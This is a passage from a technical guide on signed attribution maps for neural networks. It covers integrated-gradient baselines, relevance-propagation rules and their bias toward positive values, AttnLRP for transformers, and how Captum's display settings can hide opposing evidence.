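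Two studies of handwritten digits used a baseline of zero, but zero represented a different shade in each. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, zero is the black background, so the empty centre of a "0" matches the baseline and cannot receive any attribution. Ancona and colleagues scaled the images so that the background is −1 and a white stroke is +1, which makes zero mid-grey. In one of their maps, integrated gradients gave large attributions to the empty centre of a "0", where the absence of a stroke is useful evidence.

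### Choosing a baseline

With any constant baseline, integrated gradients gives zero attribution to pixels that match the baseline value, even if they matter to the prediction. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) makes this point and proposes expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from a dataset. With this averaging, no single brightness automatically receives zero attribution.

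Averaging contributions over baselines can hide a region's effects. If half the baselines for region C are 0 and half are −2, its contributions of −3 and +3 average to zero, even though the region opposes the score compared with some baseline images and supports it compared with others.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) emphasises that other baselines assume different things about what it means for a feature to be missing. A blurred copy of the image removes detail but leaves smooth areas almost unchanged, so those areas receive values near zero. Random noise does not hide any particular colour, but neighbouring pixels of the same colour may fall on different sides of their baselines and so receive opposite signs, even if their gradients are identical. Averaging over many noise images reduces this effect.

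Benchmark scores also depend on the baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared baselines on 500 ImageNet images with ResNet18. Its measure, DiffID, is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred image. The paper's own method, which takes a different path from the baseline to the image, varied less, from 0.314 to 0.345. DiffID measures how well a map ranks pixels, not whether its negative values are correct.

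A benchmark may also fail to show which baseline is better. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), a paper on networks that model physical systems, found that a zero baseline and an average baseline gave similarly faithful results on two problems. It still recommends reporting the baseline, because changing the baseline changes the question being answered, and the resulting maps may not be correlated.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* suggests choosing a baseline by asking, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Healthy skin is a more sensible baseline than a black image for explaining why a dark lesion raised a cancer score. If there is no strong reason to prefer one baseline, it is worth trying at least two. A contribution that is negative under both is better evidence that a region opposes the prediction than one whose sign changes.

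### The case for stating the baseline

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue that many methods are imprecise because they leave the baseline unstated. They show that gradient times input is integrated gradients with one step and a zero baseline. They also criticise methods that multiply gradients by a hidden layer's activations. These methods implicitly use zero activations as the baseline, but there may be no identifiable input image that produces them throughout the layer.

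Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using a baseline image that contains no signal and has a score near zero. Cui and Fan disagree. They say that only the input should determine the baseline, and that any image will do if the analyst explains the result as a difference from that image. They point out that DETR, a network that finds objects in photographs, produces boxes and class scores even for a completely black image.

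Cui and Fan are right that completeness does not require a baseline score near zero. Such a score is convenient because the attributions then add up to roughly the score itself, but it is not enough to make a good baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues note that tiny changes to a photograph of a microscope could give it a score of zero for "elephant". With that baseline, the attributions could partly reflect the microscope.

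Cui and Fan propose evaluating methods by their attribution error, which is the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output from the baseline to the input. Using 5,000 ImageNet images and a VGG network, they compared LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that keeps only positive gradients, with a version that keeps negative gradients and with their own method, which applies integrated gradients to a hidden layer using 256 steps. The table shows the errors for three of the five stages they tested.

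| Stage of the network | LayerCAM | LayerCAM with negative gradients | Cui and Fan's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest the image) | 287.7 | 9.3 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 91.1 | 7.3 | 0.09 |
| 5 (nearest the output) | 17.1 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

Keeping negative gradients removed most of the error at every stage. Discarding them leaves support that adds up to much more than the score. Integrated gradients reduced the error further but took longer (7.7 minutes for the first stage, compared with 0.2 minutes for ordinary LayerCAM).

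The results for DETR on 1,194 photographs show that the sum of the contributions needs checking even with many steps. Cui and Fan's method used 256 steps, or 2,000 for images with large errors. Its error for the class logit was still 2.7 for features from the middle of the network and 0.5 for features closer to the output. ODAM, a version of LayerCAM for object detectors, had an error of 15.8 for the same logit.

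These experiments are good evidence that a single gradient can give the wrong total, but much weaker evidence that the individual values are correct, because integrated gradients is designed to have a small attribution error if it uses enough steps. Cui and Fan also acknowledge that comparing methods with different baselines is not strictly appropriate.

They reject tests that remove features, using the example of a couple who have a child. Without the man there would be no child, so such a test would give him all the credit. It would also give the woman all the credit, so this is a fair objection to using occlusion to divide credit. Shapley values would give each parent half. But removing features can reveal errors that checking the sum cannot. If a method gave −5 to $x_1$ and 7 to $x_2$, its attribution error would be zero because the two values add up to the score of 2. Setting $x_2$ to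 zero would raise the score to 6, which would show that the attribution for $x_2$ had the wrong sign.

### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods for one image. Sampling makes Shapley values practical but adds random error.

| Method | Needs gradients? | Model runs | Treatment of interactions | Noise in the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Yes | 1 forward and backward | Uses only the gradient at the image | Often high for single pixels |
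| Integrated gradients | Yes | Usually 20–300 forward and backward | Changes all features together | Often high for single pixels |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | Yes, with modified gradients | 1 forward and backward, plus a baseline run | Averages the slope at each unit | Often high for single pixels |
| Occlusion | No | 1 per region, plus the original | Removes one region while the rest stay | Lower for patches, but depends on patch size |
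| Shapley values | No | Regions × sampled orders | Averages over combinations of regions | Depends on the number of orders |

If the analyst can only send images to a model and read its scores, the available methods are occlusion and Shapley values. Occlusion suits a claim about removing a single region. Shapley values are better for dividing a score among a few regions that interact, if the analyst has enough compute for the required model runs. Both methods mix parts of the image with parts of the baseline, which can produce images unlike any in the network's training data.

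When gradients are available, integrated gradients is a sensible default for a detailed map because the analyst can check the map's sum. DeepLIFT is a faster alternative if the software supports all the network's components. Gradient times input is useful for a quick look, or for a network that is nearly linear between the baseline and the image.

Interactions between pixels can make occlusion and integrated gradients rank the same pixels differently. For the "0" with the empty centre, Ancona and colleagues removed pixels in the order each method ranked them. Following occlusion's ranking had more effect at first, but after about 20 pixels, following integrated gradients' ranking had more. They suggest that pixels in the centre mattered little individually but a lot when many were removed together.

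Gradient-based maps of large image networks often have positive and negative pixels scattered side by side, and Ancona and colleagues found their signs unreliable on Inception V3. Part of the noise comes from the images between the baseline and the input. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) reduces it by introducing the least important features first instead of changing all pixels at the same rate. In an example with a flower pot, this left less noise outside the pot. Adding up the signed values over a region also cancels some of the noise, so a claim that a region opposes the score is usually safer than the same claim about a single pixel.

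## Computing signed relevance layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation also divides the score among the input values, but it works backwards from the output one layer at a time. It is a family of rules, some of which keep negative values, though some of the most popular remove them.

### How the method divides the score

The output unit starts with a relevance equal to the score. The method divides this relevance among the units in the layer below, then repeats this for each lower layer until it reaches the pixels. Bach and colleagues define the method by two constraints. The shares a unit passes down must add up to its relevance, and its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from the layer above. Together, these constraints keep total relevance the same in every layer, a property called conservation.

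A rule can satisfy conservation and still give meaningless relevance values. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule that divides a linear classifier's score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the four-region example, A, B, C and D contribute 6, −4, −3 and 2, so the score is 1 and the absolute values add up to 15. The rule would give 0.40 to A, 0.27 to B, 0.20 to C and 0.13 to D. These values add up to the score, but B and C receive positive relevance even though they oppose the prediction.

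The basic rule uses signed contributions instead. Let $z_{ij}$ be the value of unit $i$ multiplied by the weight of its connection to unit $j$ in the layer above, and let $z_j$ be the sum of these contributions plus any bias. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, unit $i$ receives the share

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j.$$

The share has the opposite sign from $R_j$ when $z_{ij}$ and $z_j$ have opposite signs. An input can therefore receive a negative share either by weakening a unit that supports the score or by strengthening a unit that opposes the score.

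Both cases occur in the two-input network from the previous section. At the input (1, 1), $h_1$ contributes 3 to the score of 2 and $h_2$ contributes −1, so these are their relevances. The rule then divides each relevance between the two inputs.

| Input | Share from $h_1$ | Share from $h_2$ | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | +6 | +1 | 7 |
| $x_2$ | −3 | −2 | −5 |

The second input weakens $h_1$, which raises the score, and strengthens $h_2$, which lowers it, so both of its shares are negative. The first input receives +1 from $h_2$ because it weakens that unit.

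Bach and colleagues tested negative relevance on handwritten digits by computing the relevance for the class 9 on images of a 4. The gap at the top of the 4 received negative relevance, because a 9 would have a stroke there. They then inverted the pixels with negative relevance, starting with the most negative. The prediction for 4 fell sharply and the prediction for 9 rose moderately. When they did the same to images of a 3 with the class 8, the network classified the altered digits as 8s partway through. This is good evidence that the signs were meaningful for these digits. Inverting is an obvious way to replace a pixel here because almost every pixel is either black or white, but photographs have no equally obvious replacement.

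### Why the basic rule often equals gradient times input

The basic rule gives the two-input network the same values as gradient times input, 7 and −5. Ancona and colleagues proved that this always happens in certain networks, and the reason is simple. Suppose a unit's relevance equals its output $h_j$ multiplied by the gradient $g_j$ of the score with respect to that output. This is true of the output unit, whose relevance is the score and whose gradient is 1. An active ReLU's output equals its input, so $h_j = z_j$, and the share of a unit $i$ with value $x_i$ and weight $w_{ij}$ is

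$$\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, h_j g_j = x_i w_{ij} g_j.$$

Summing these shares over all the units above gives $x_i$ times its gradient. An inactive ReLU outputs zero and passes on no relevance under either method. The same step applies to each layer down to the pixels.

*When Explanations Lie* shows that the basic rule and gradient times input are equivalent only if the network consists entirely of linear layers (including convolutions), max pooling and ReLUs. Other components break the equivalence. If the score is $\tanh(x)$, a function that levels off near 1, and the input is 2, the basic rule gives the input the whole score, 0.96. Gradient times input gives it only 0.14, because the curve is almost flat at that point.

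Bach and colleagues present relevance propagation as an alternative to methods that use gradients. For ReLU networks, however, the basic rule has the same weaknesses as gradient times input. It implicitly uses a baseline of zero, it misses features whose effect has levelled off, and its maps of deep networks are often noisy. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) describes relevance propagation in general as a product of modified gradient matrices. Whether a method's maps show opposition therefore depends mainly on how the method modifies the gradient and whether it keeps the sign, rather than on whether it belongs to the "gradient" or the "relevance" family.

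### The epsilon rule and the bias

The basic rule can give extreme values when a unit's contributions nearly cancel. If a unit has a relevance of 1 and contributions of 5 and −4.99, their total is 0.01 and the shares are 500 and −499. The epsilon rule adds a small positive number $\varepsilon$ to the size of the denominator:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

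With $\varepsilon = 0.09$, the shares become 50 and −49.9. Each share keeps its sign, but the two add up to only 0.1 because the added term absorbs the rest. In the two-input network, $\varepsilon = 1$ gives 2.33 and −1.67, which add up to 0.67 instead of 2. A large $\varepsilon$ could also change the sign of a pixel's relevance, because it shrinks the shares from some units more than those from others.

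Biases also receive relevance. Adding a bias of −0.5 to $h_1$, as in the previous section, lowers the score to 0.5. The basic rule still assigns 7 and −5 to the inputs, and it assigns the remaining −1.5 to the bias.

Some implementations leave the bias out of $z_j$ so that the inputs' shares add up exactly to the unit's relevance. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, warn that this can reverse the shares' signs. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 1 has contributions of 3 and −4 and a bias of 2, for a total of 1. With the bias included, the inputs receive 3 and −4. Without it, the total is −1 and the inputs receive −3 and 4, which add up to 1 as conservation requires but have the wrong signs.

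### The alpha-beta rule

Another way to avoid small denominators is to divide the positive and negative contributions separately. Writing $z_{ij}^+$ and $z_{ij}^-$ for the positive and negative parts of $z_{ij}$, the alpha-beta rule is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+} - \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

Both fractions are positive, so the minus sign makes the second term negative when $R_j$ is positive. Papers differ in the sign they put before $\beta$. Bach and colleagues use a plus sign and require $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so their $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ is the same as $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ here.

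With that setting, $h_1$ receives 2 × 2 = 4 and $h_2$ receives −1 × 2 = −2. The first input then receives 8 from $h_1$ and 2 from $h_2$, and the second receives −4 from each. The inputs' totals are 10 and −8, which still add up to 2.

The amount of negative relevance depends partly on the choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, because the rule doesn't account for how large the negative contributions are compared with the positive ones. Suppose a unit has contributions of 10 and −0.1 and a relevance of 9.9. The basic rule returns 10 and −0.1, but $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ gives 19.8 and −9.9, which raises the negative relevance from 1% to 50% of the size of the positive relevance.

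Binder and colleagues prove a limit on this exaggeration. For a score of 1, the negative relevance after $t$ layers cannot add up to more than

$$2^{t-1} \beta (1+\beta)^{t-1}$$

in size. With $\beta = 1$ and two layers, the limit is 4 for each point of score. The two-input network, which has a score of 2, reaches this limit exactly with its −8. With $\beta = 0$, the limit is zero.

### Rules that keep only positive contributions

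Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ removes the negative term. In the two-input network, $h_1$ then receives the whole score and passes all of it to the first input, so the inputs have relevance 2 and 0. The second input gets no relevance even though it opposes the prediction, and setting it to zero would raise the score from 2 to 6. Checking conservation would not detect this omission, because the relevances still sum to 2.

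The same rule appears under several names. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, list the z-plus rule and Excitation Backprop as equivalents. Deep Taylor decomposition uses the rule for layers that follow a ReLU. It has other rules for pixel values, which may be negative, and these are also designed to avoid negative results.

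The gamma rule is a partial version. It gives positive contributions extra weight, controlled by a setting $\gamma$:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k \left( z_{kj} + \gamma z_{kj}^+ \right)} R_j$$

With $\gamma = 0$ and no biases, this is the basic rule. As $\gamma$ increases, it approaches the positive-only rule. The table shows each rule's results for the two-input network.

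| Rule | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 7 | −5 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 2.33 | −1.67 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 10 | −8 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 3.33 | −1.33 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 10$ | 2.16 | −0.16 |
| Positive-only, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 2 | 0 |

A positive-only rule can still produce misleading negative values when the score itself is negative. Suppose the output is $h_1 - 3h_2$ and equals −2. The only positive contribution comes from $h_1$, so $h_1$ receives all of the −2 and passes it to the first input. But the first input supports this score, since setting it to zero would lower the score to −6. An analyst who explains a class with a negative logit could get a completely blue map of the regions that support the class.

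Anyone who bases a claim on relevance propagation should state the rule and its settings, because readers cannot tell from the method's name alone whether opposing regions could have appeared.

### Why practitioners use positive-leaning rules

Positive-leaning rules usually give cleaner maps and do better on standard removal tests. Binder and colleagues compared settings on 1,000 ImageNet images with three networks by removing the highest-ranked parts first and measuring the effect on the prediction. Results worsened when $\beta$ was too high or $\gamma$ too low. In a vision transformer, Achtibat and colleagues raised one method's faithfulness score from 2.53 to 6.06 by replacing the epsilon rule with the gamma rule.

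These results are a good reason to use such rules to find supporting regions. They provide little evidence about opposing regions, because a rule can rank the strongest support correctly while shrinking or removing all negative relevance.

Many practitioners combine rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the epsilon rule for the final classification layer and the alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers below it.

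### Why the maps hardly depend on the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf show in *When Explanations Lie* that positive-only rules also make the maps almost independent of the class being explained. This is a more serious problem than missing values.

Under a positive-only rule, each layer divides relevance into nonnegative fractions that add up to 1. Repeating this many times averages the relevance out. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 70% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 30% to the other. Relevance that starts as (1, 0) becomes (0.7, 0.3), then (0.58, 0.42), and after five layers it is about (0.505, 0.495). Relevance that starts as (0, 1) ends as about (0.495, 0.505). The two starting points could represent different classes, yet they produce nearly the same map.

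Negative shares can prevent the difference between the two units from shrinking. If the fractions were 1.5 and −0.5, which also add up to 1, the difference would double at each layer.

Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Each layer of a positive-only method corresponds to a matrix with no negative entries. Under fairly mild conditions, the product of an infinite sequence of such matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, which maps every starting vector to a multiple of the same pattern. After convergence, the network's last layers can only scale the map or reverse its sign everywhere. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the theorem does not show how close they come to this limit. Convergence is slower in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones.

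To measure how much the starting relevance values affect the direction of the result, the researchers used 200 images for each of three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network with six layers. They started the backward pass from pairs of random relevance values and compared the results using cosine similarity, which is 1 when one result is a positive multiple of the other. Every modified method except the basic rule and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99. In the small network, the median for the positive-only rule was above 0.999999.

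They also compared maps for the correct class with maps for a randomly chosen class. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

The setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ also converged, even though it produces negative relevance. Choosing a different class can therefore leave a map's blue regions nearly unchanged or swap them with the red ones. Larger values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ reduced the problem in VGG-16 but made the maps noisy.

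Combining rules helps only partly. When the researchers used the basic rule for the fully connected layers of VGG-16 and the alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers, the choice of class could change the strength of broad areas but not the details highlighted within them. The combination did not solve the problem in ResNet-50. The researchers concluded that contrastive variants do not solve it either, as these change the starting point or subtract two maps but leave the convergence in place.

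DeepLIFT avoided convergence because its rule for linear layers lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When the researchers removed this interaction but kept both kinds of relevance, DeepLIFT converged too. Negative relevance alone therefore does not prevent convergence, as the result for $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ also shows.

### Positive propagation and positive aggregation

Khakzar and colleagues ran a similar comparison with VGG-16 on photographs from PASCAL VOC07. For each image, they made one map for the highest-scoring class and one for the lowest-scoring class, and measured how strongly the edge patterns in the two maps correlated. They compared methods that favour positive values with versions that do not.

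| Method | Both signs kept | Positive values only, or absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Gradient and guided backpropagation | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| Grad-CAM, last convolutional layer | 0.03 | 0.69 |

The first two rows concern positive propagation, in which a method discards negative signals on the way back through the network. The last row concerns aggregation, in which a method combines a layer's channels into a single map. Ordinary Grad-CAM adds signed values, then removes negative totals. The altered version took absolute values before adding, so opposing channels could no longer cancel. At earlier layers, its correlation rose to between 0.94 and 0.99.

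They confirmed the pattern with the Pointing Game, using images containing several kinds of object. In a restricted version, they used the map for the highest-scoring class to look for every object, which should reduce accuracy if the maps for different classes differ. Accuracy fell from 51.1% to 44.2% with the basic relevance rule, but only from 50.6% to 50.0% with the positive-only rule.

A correlation of 0.59 is still fairly high, and Khakzar and colleagues acknowledge that even the versions without a positive bias gave similar maps for many images. Keeping negative values seems to be necessary but not sufficient for a map that depends on the class.

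### When blue means irrelevant

In some relevance maps, negative values mark weak influence rather than opposition. *Relative Attributing Propagation* (Nam, Gur and colleagues, 2020) gives positive relevance to units with a large influence and negative relevance to units with little influence. Its aim is to avoid the mixture of red and blue pixels that the alpha-beta rule often produces on an object.

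The method starts in the second-to-last layer by replacing each unit's relevance with its absolute value and rescaling the results to preserve the total. Bach and colleagues used the same calculation to show that conservation is not enough. In the layers below, the method continues to divide relevance according to the size of the contributions, then subtracts an equal amount from every active unit's relevance, which makes the relevance of the least influential units negative.

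Nam and colleagues state that the method separates units by how much they contribute, not by the direction of the contribution. Their heatmaps typically show a red object on a blue background, where blue means "irrelevant". A region that strongly opposed the prediction could therefore be red. The method also satisfies conservation.

Ordinary relevance propagation marks irrelevant inputs differently. *What is relevant in a text document?* distinguishes parts that support a decision, parts that oppose it, and parts that are not involved. The uninvolved parts should have values near zero. Blue can therefore have different meanings in two heatmaps with the same colours, even when both come from methods based on relevance propagation.

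Nam and colleagues evaluated their maps partly by how well the positive values matched the outlines of objects, and they expected negative values to fall on parts of the image unrelated to the prediction. This suits their purpose, but it does not test whether regions with negative values lower the score.

### Relevance propagation in transformers

The original rules do not handle some transformer operations well. Attention layers multiply softmax weights by other computed values, and normalisation layers rescale the values that pass through them. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions applied relevance rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the other main type of block.

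Achtibat and colleagues developed AttnLRP to cover the whole network. When a layer multiplies two values, each receives half of the product's relevance. Normalisation passes relevance on unchanged. For the attention softmax, an input $x_i$ with output $s_i$ receives

$$x_i \left( R_i - s_i \sum_k R_k \right),$$

where $R_i$ is the relevance of its output. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 1, so the outputs are about 0.73 and 0.27, and only the first output has relevance, equal to 1. The first input receives 0.54 and the second −0.27. The second is negative because raising it would take attention away from the first. The remaining 0.73 goes to a bias term. Earlier methods that forced the inputs to receive everything could become unstable, and in one example their relevances reached about $10^{15}$, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4.

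The treatment of negative relevance in the rest of the network depends on the type of model. For language models, AttnLRP uses the epsilon rule in the linear layers, which keeps both signs. For vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues found the epsilon rule's maps too noisy and recommend the gamma rule for convolutions and for linear layers outside attention. They also suggest the z-plus rule can improve the softmax step, where it would remove values like the −0.27 above. An analyst who follows these recommendations will therefore see weaker opposition in images than in text.

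They tested the methods by replacing parts of the input with a baseline, once from most to least relevant and once in the opposite order. The faithfulness score is the area between the two resulting curves, and a higher score is better. CP-LRP is an earlier version that treats the attention weights as constants. Gradient-weighted attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers and keeps only positive values; it is not a form of relevance propagation.

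| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 6.06 (gamma rule) | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP did best on all three tests. Attention rollout came second on Wikipedia even though, as Achtibat and colleagues point out, it cannot show counteracting evidence. A high faithfulness score is therefore not evidence that a method handles opposition correctly. The test also relies on the assumption that removing the lowest-ranked parts should have little effect, but removing parts that oppose a prediction should raise the prediction's score.

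The researchers do not always treat negative relevance as opposition. In a question about a 1922 expedition to Mount Everest, CP-LRP highlighted irrelevant words such as "attracts". AttnLRP gave these words little or negative relevance, which the researchers count in its favour. But an irrelevant word should have relevance close to zero, so a clearly negative value would be an error.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP's rule for products can give different results for two networks that compute the same function. For example, if a network computes $(a \times b) \times c$ and the result has a relevance of 1, then $c$ receives ½ while $a$ and $b$ receive ¼ each. If it computes $a \times (b \times c)$, then $a$ receives ½. The signs agree in this case, but a pixel's relevance is the sum of many such shares, so different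 sizes could change the sign of the sum. The paper also compares relevance with leave-one-out, which occludes one input at a time, and suggests that errors in the softmax step may also contribute to the disagreement between them.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier methods violated conservation by giving no relevance to position. Transformers receive the position of each word or image patch as well as its content, so a patch's relevance may come from where it is as well as from what it shows.

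A method may compute signed relevance but discard the sign before reporting its scores. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a version of AttnLRP to measure how much each input matters to a forecasting model. This version multiplies each input by a modified gradient to get a signed value, then averages the absolute values over many examples. That is reasonable for ranking inputs by importance, but the final scores cannot show which inputs lowered a forecast.

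## Displaying and reading a signed map

The methods in the last two sections produce signed numbers, but most people see only the coloured map made from them. An opposing region can be invisible on the map even when the attributions are correct.

### Turning attributions into colours

The first step is to add up each pixel's attributions across the colour channels. Summing, unlike taking a norm, preserves the sign. Samek and colleagues point out that this lets a heatmap show evidence against a decision.

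A signed map needs one colour for positive values, another for negative values, and a neutral colour such as white at zero. Bach and colleagues divide every value by the largest absolute value in the map, so the results lie between −1 and 1 and zero stays at zero. Stretching the scale from the smallest value to the largest would move zero away from the middle. If attributions run from −2 to +8, the neutral colour falls at +3, and a supporting pixel with a value of +1 gets the colour for opposition.

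Different tools use the same colours for different things. Relevance maps usually show support in red and opposition in blue, but Captum shows support in green and opposition in red. In one map, for a classifier trained to detect polygons, Bach and colleagues use a rainbow scale where green means zero. Polygons appear in yellow and red, empty areas in green, and circles in light blue, which means weak opposition. This makes sense because training images labelled "polygon" could also contain circles.

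Maps that readers will compare need the same scale. If each map has its own scale, one with values up to ±10 looks as intense as one with values up to ±0.1. Bach and colleagues warn that scaling each image separately can make noise prominent when the image contains none of the classes. They suggest dividing by the largest value across a set of images instead. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* does this for maps of tumour tissue, although it scales some illustrations locally. On a shared scale, one extreme value can make every other map look faint, so it helps to print the scale's limits next to each map.

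Readers cannot easily add up colours by eye, so the analyst should also report the sum of the positive attributions, the sum of the negative ones, and the net. Totals of +10.5 and −8.2 give the same net, +2.3, as totals of +2.4 and −0.1, but in the first case the negative attributions cancel most of the positive ones, while in the second there is almost no opposition.

### Captum's display options

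Captum draws maps with a function called `visualize_image_attr`. It sums the channels correctly, but its `sign` setting then determines which values appear.

| Setting | Colours | How opposing pixels appear |
|---|---|---|
| `absolute_value` (default) | White to blue | The same as supporting pixels |
| `positive` | White to green | White, like pixels with no effect |
| `negative` | White to red | Red, on a scale of their own |
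| `all` | Red through white to green | Red |

In Captum's current source code, the visualization function's default sign setting is still `absolute_value`. An analyst can therefore compute signed integrated gradients and get an unsigned picture, as the usage example in the function's documentation does. The default map is also blue, and someone used to relevance maps could mistake that for opposition. Two of the display styles, `masked_image` and `alpha_scaling`, cannot show both signs and give an error when the sign setting is `all`.

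Even with `all`, weak opposition spread over a large area can be nearly invisible. Suppose 10 pixels have attributions of +100 and 100 pixels have attributions of −2. The negative attributions add up to −200, a fifth the size of the positive total, but each negative pixel appears at only 2% of full red. With `negative`, Captum sets the scale from the negative values alone, so the same pixels appear in full red. Someone comparing separate positive and negative maps could wrongly conclude that support and opposition are equally strong.

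Captum also clips extreme values. By default, it gives the same full colour to the largest absolute values that together make up about 2% of the total. Suppose 10,000 pixels have attributions of +1 and a small spot of 10 pixels has attributions of −20. The spot makes up just under 2% of the total, so the scale ends at 1. Each pixel in the spot then looks only as strong as a single supporting pixel, although it is 20 times stronger. Setting `outlier_perc` to 0 turns off clipping, which would show the spot correctly but make the supporting pixels almost white.

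The function has no setting for a fixed scale. To compare two maps, the analyst can plot them directly in Matplotlib with the same limits, or join them into one array before calling the function.

### Writing the caption

Captum's tutorial *Showcases integrated gradients on CIFAR10 dataset* shows how easily a reader can misread a map without a caption. It uses `all` for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, so opposing pixels are visible. In the example, the network labels a photograph of a plane as a ship, with a probability of 67%. The tutorial prints "Predicted: ship" above the maps, but the code computes the attributions for the correct class, "plane". A reader would naturally take the red pixels as evidence against "ship", but they are evidence against "plane".

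Readers could also mistake the mid-grey baseline for black, because the code creates it by multiplying the image by zero. Zero is mid-grey here because the images have been rescaled. A suitable caption would be: "Integrated gradients for the logit of 'plane', the correct class; the network predicted 'ship'. Mid-grey baseline. Green raises the logit and red lowers it. Channels summed; largest 2% of total attribution clipped." Adding the positive, negative and net totals would complete it.

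### Pooling pixels into regions

A claim about a region needs one number for the whole region. The net sum of the region's attributions estimates whether it supports or opposes the score, and the separate positive and negative sums show whether its evidence is mixed. The table gives made-up values for a photograph of a bird.

| Region | Positive sum | Negative sum | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | +6.0 | −0.5 | +5.5 |
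| Wing | +0.4 | −3.4 | −3.0 |
| Leaves | +4.0 | −4.2 | −0.2 |
| Sky | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Total | +10.5 | −8.2 | +2.3 |

The head supports the score and the wing opposes it. The leaves and the sky both have a net attribution close to zero, the sky because it has little attribution of either sign, and the leaves because their positive and negative attributions nearly cancel.

Mixed values can come from separate details or from noise. To find out which, the analyst could divide the leaves into smaller parts. If one branch has a net of +3.8 and another has −4.0, each probably contains something the network responds to. If every part still has a net near zero, positive and negative pixels are scattered together, and the analyst has little basis for concluding anything about the leaves from the map.

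A region's sum also depends on its area. A background of 5,000 pixels with an average attribution of −0.001 sums to −5, while a spot of 100 pixels with an average of −0.03 sums to −3, even though its pixels oppose the score 30 times as strongly on average. Reporting the area or the average alongside the sum makes this clear.

It is best to choose the regions before looking at the map. If someone draws a line around the blue pixels, the attributions inside it will always have a negative sum, even if the map is pure noise. Object parts, a fixed grid and the output of a segmentation program avoid this problem.

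### A handwritten 3 explained as a 9

The earlier relevance map of a handwritten 3, from Samek and colleagues, explains the score for 9. It shows the upper-left gap in blue, as opposition, and the lower-left gap in red, as support. The colours of these gaps depend on the value that represents an empty pixel, because the basic relevance rule gives no relevance to a pixel with a value of zero. The table shows this for a linear classifier with made-up weights, in which a stroke at the upper left raises the score for 9 and a stroke at the lower left lowers it.

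| Region | Weight | Relevance if background is 0 | Relevance if background is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-left gap | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Lower-left gap | −1 | 0 | +1 |

The coloured gaps therefore suggest that background pixels were not zero in this experiment, although the method may instead have distributed the relevance of the bias terms among the pixels, an option Bach and colleagues mention. If the digits were stored with 0 for black and 1 for white, the same network design and rule could give a map with no colour in either gap. A reader might then wrongly conclude that the missing stroke did not matter.

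The lower-left gap supports 9, but it doesn't help the network choose between 9 and 3, since neither digit has a stroke there. The upper-left gap does help with that choice. In a separate map for the class 3, made from the same kind of image, Samek and colleagues describe the missing stroke on the left as strong evidence for 3.

They also note that the network can use a gap only if its training made the gap informative. A network trained without any 3s could not learn that missing strokes on the left distinguish a 3 from an 8 or a 9.

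### Words for and against a sentiment

In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) extended relevance propagation to recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. They used it to find which words were responsible for a network's prediction among five sentiment classes, from very negative to very positive.

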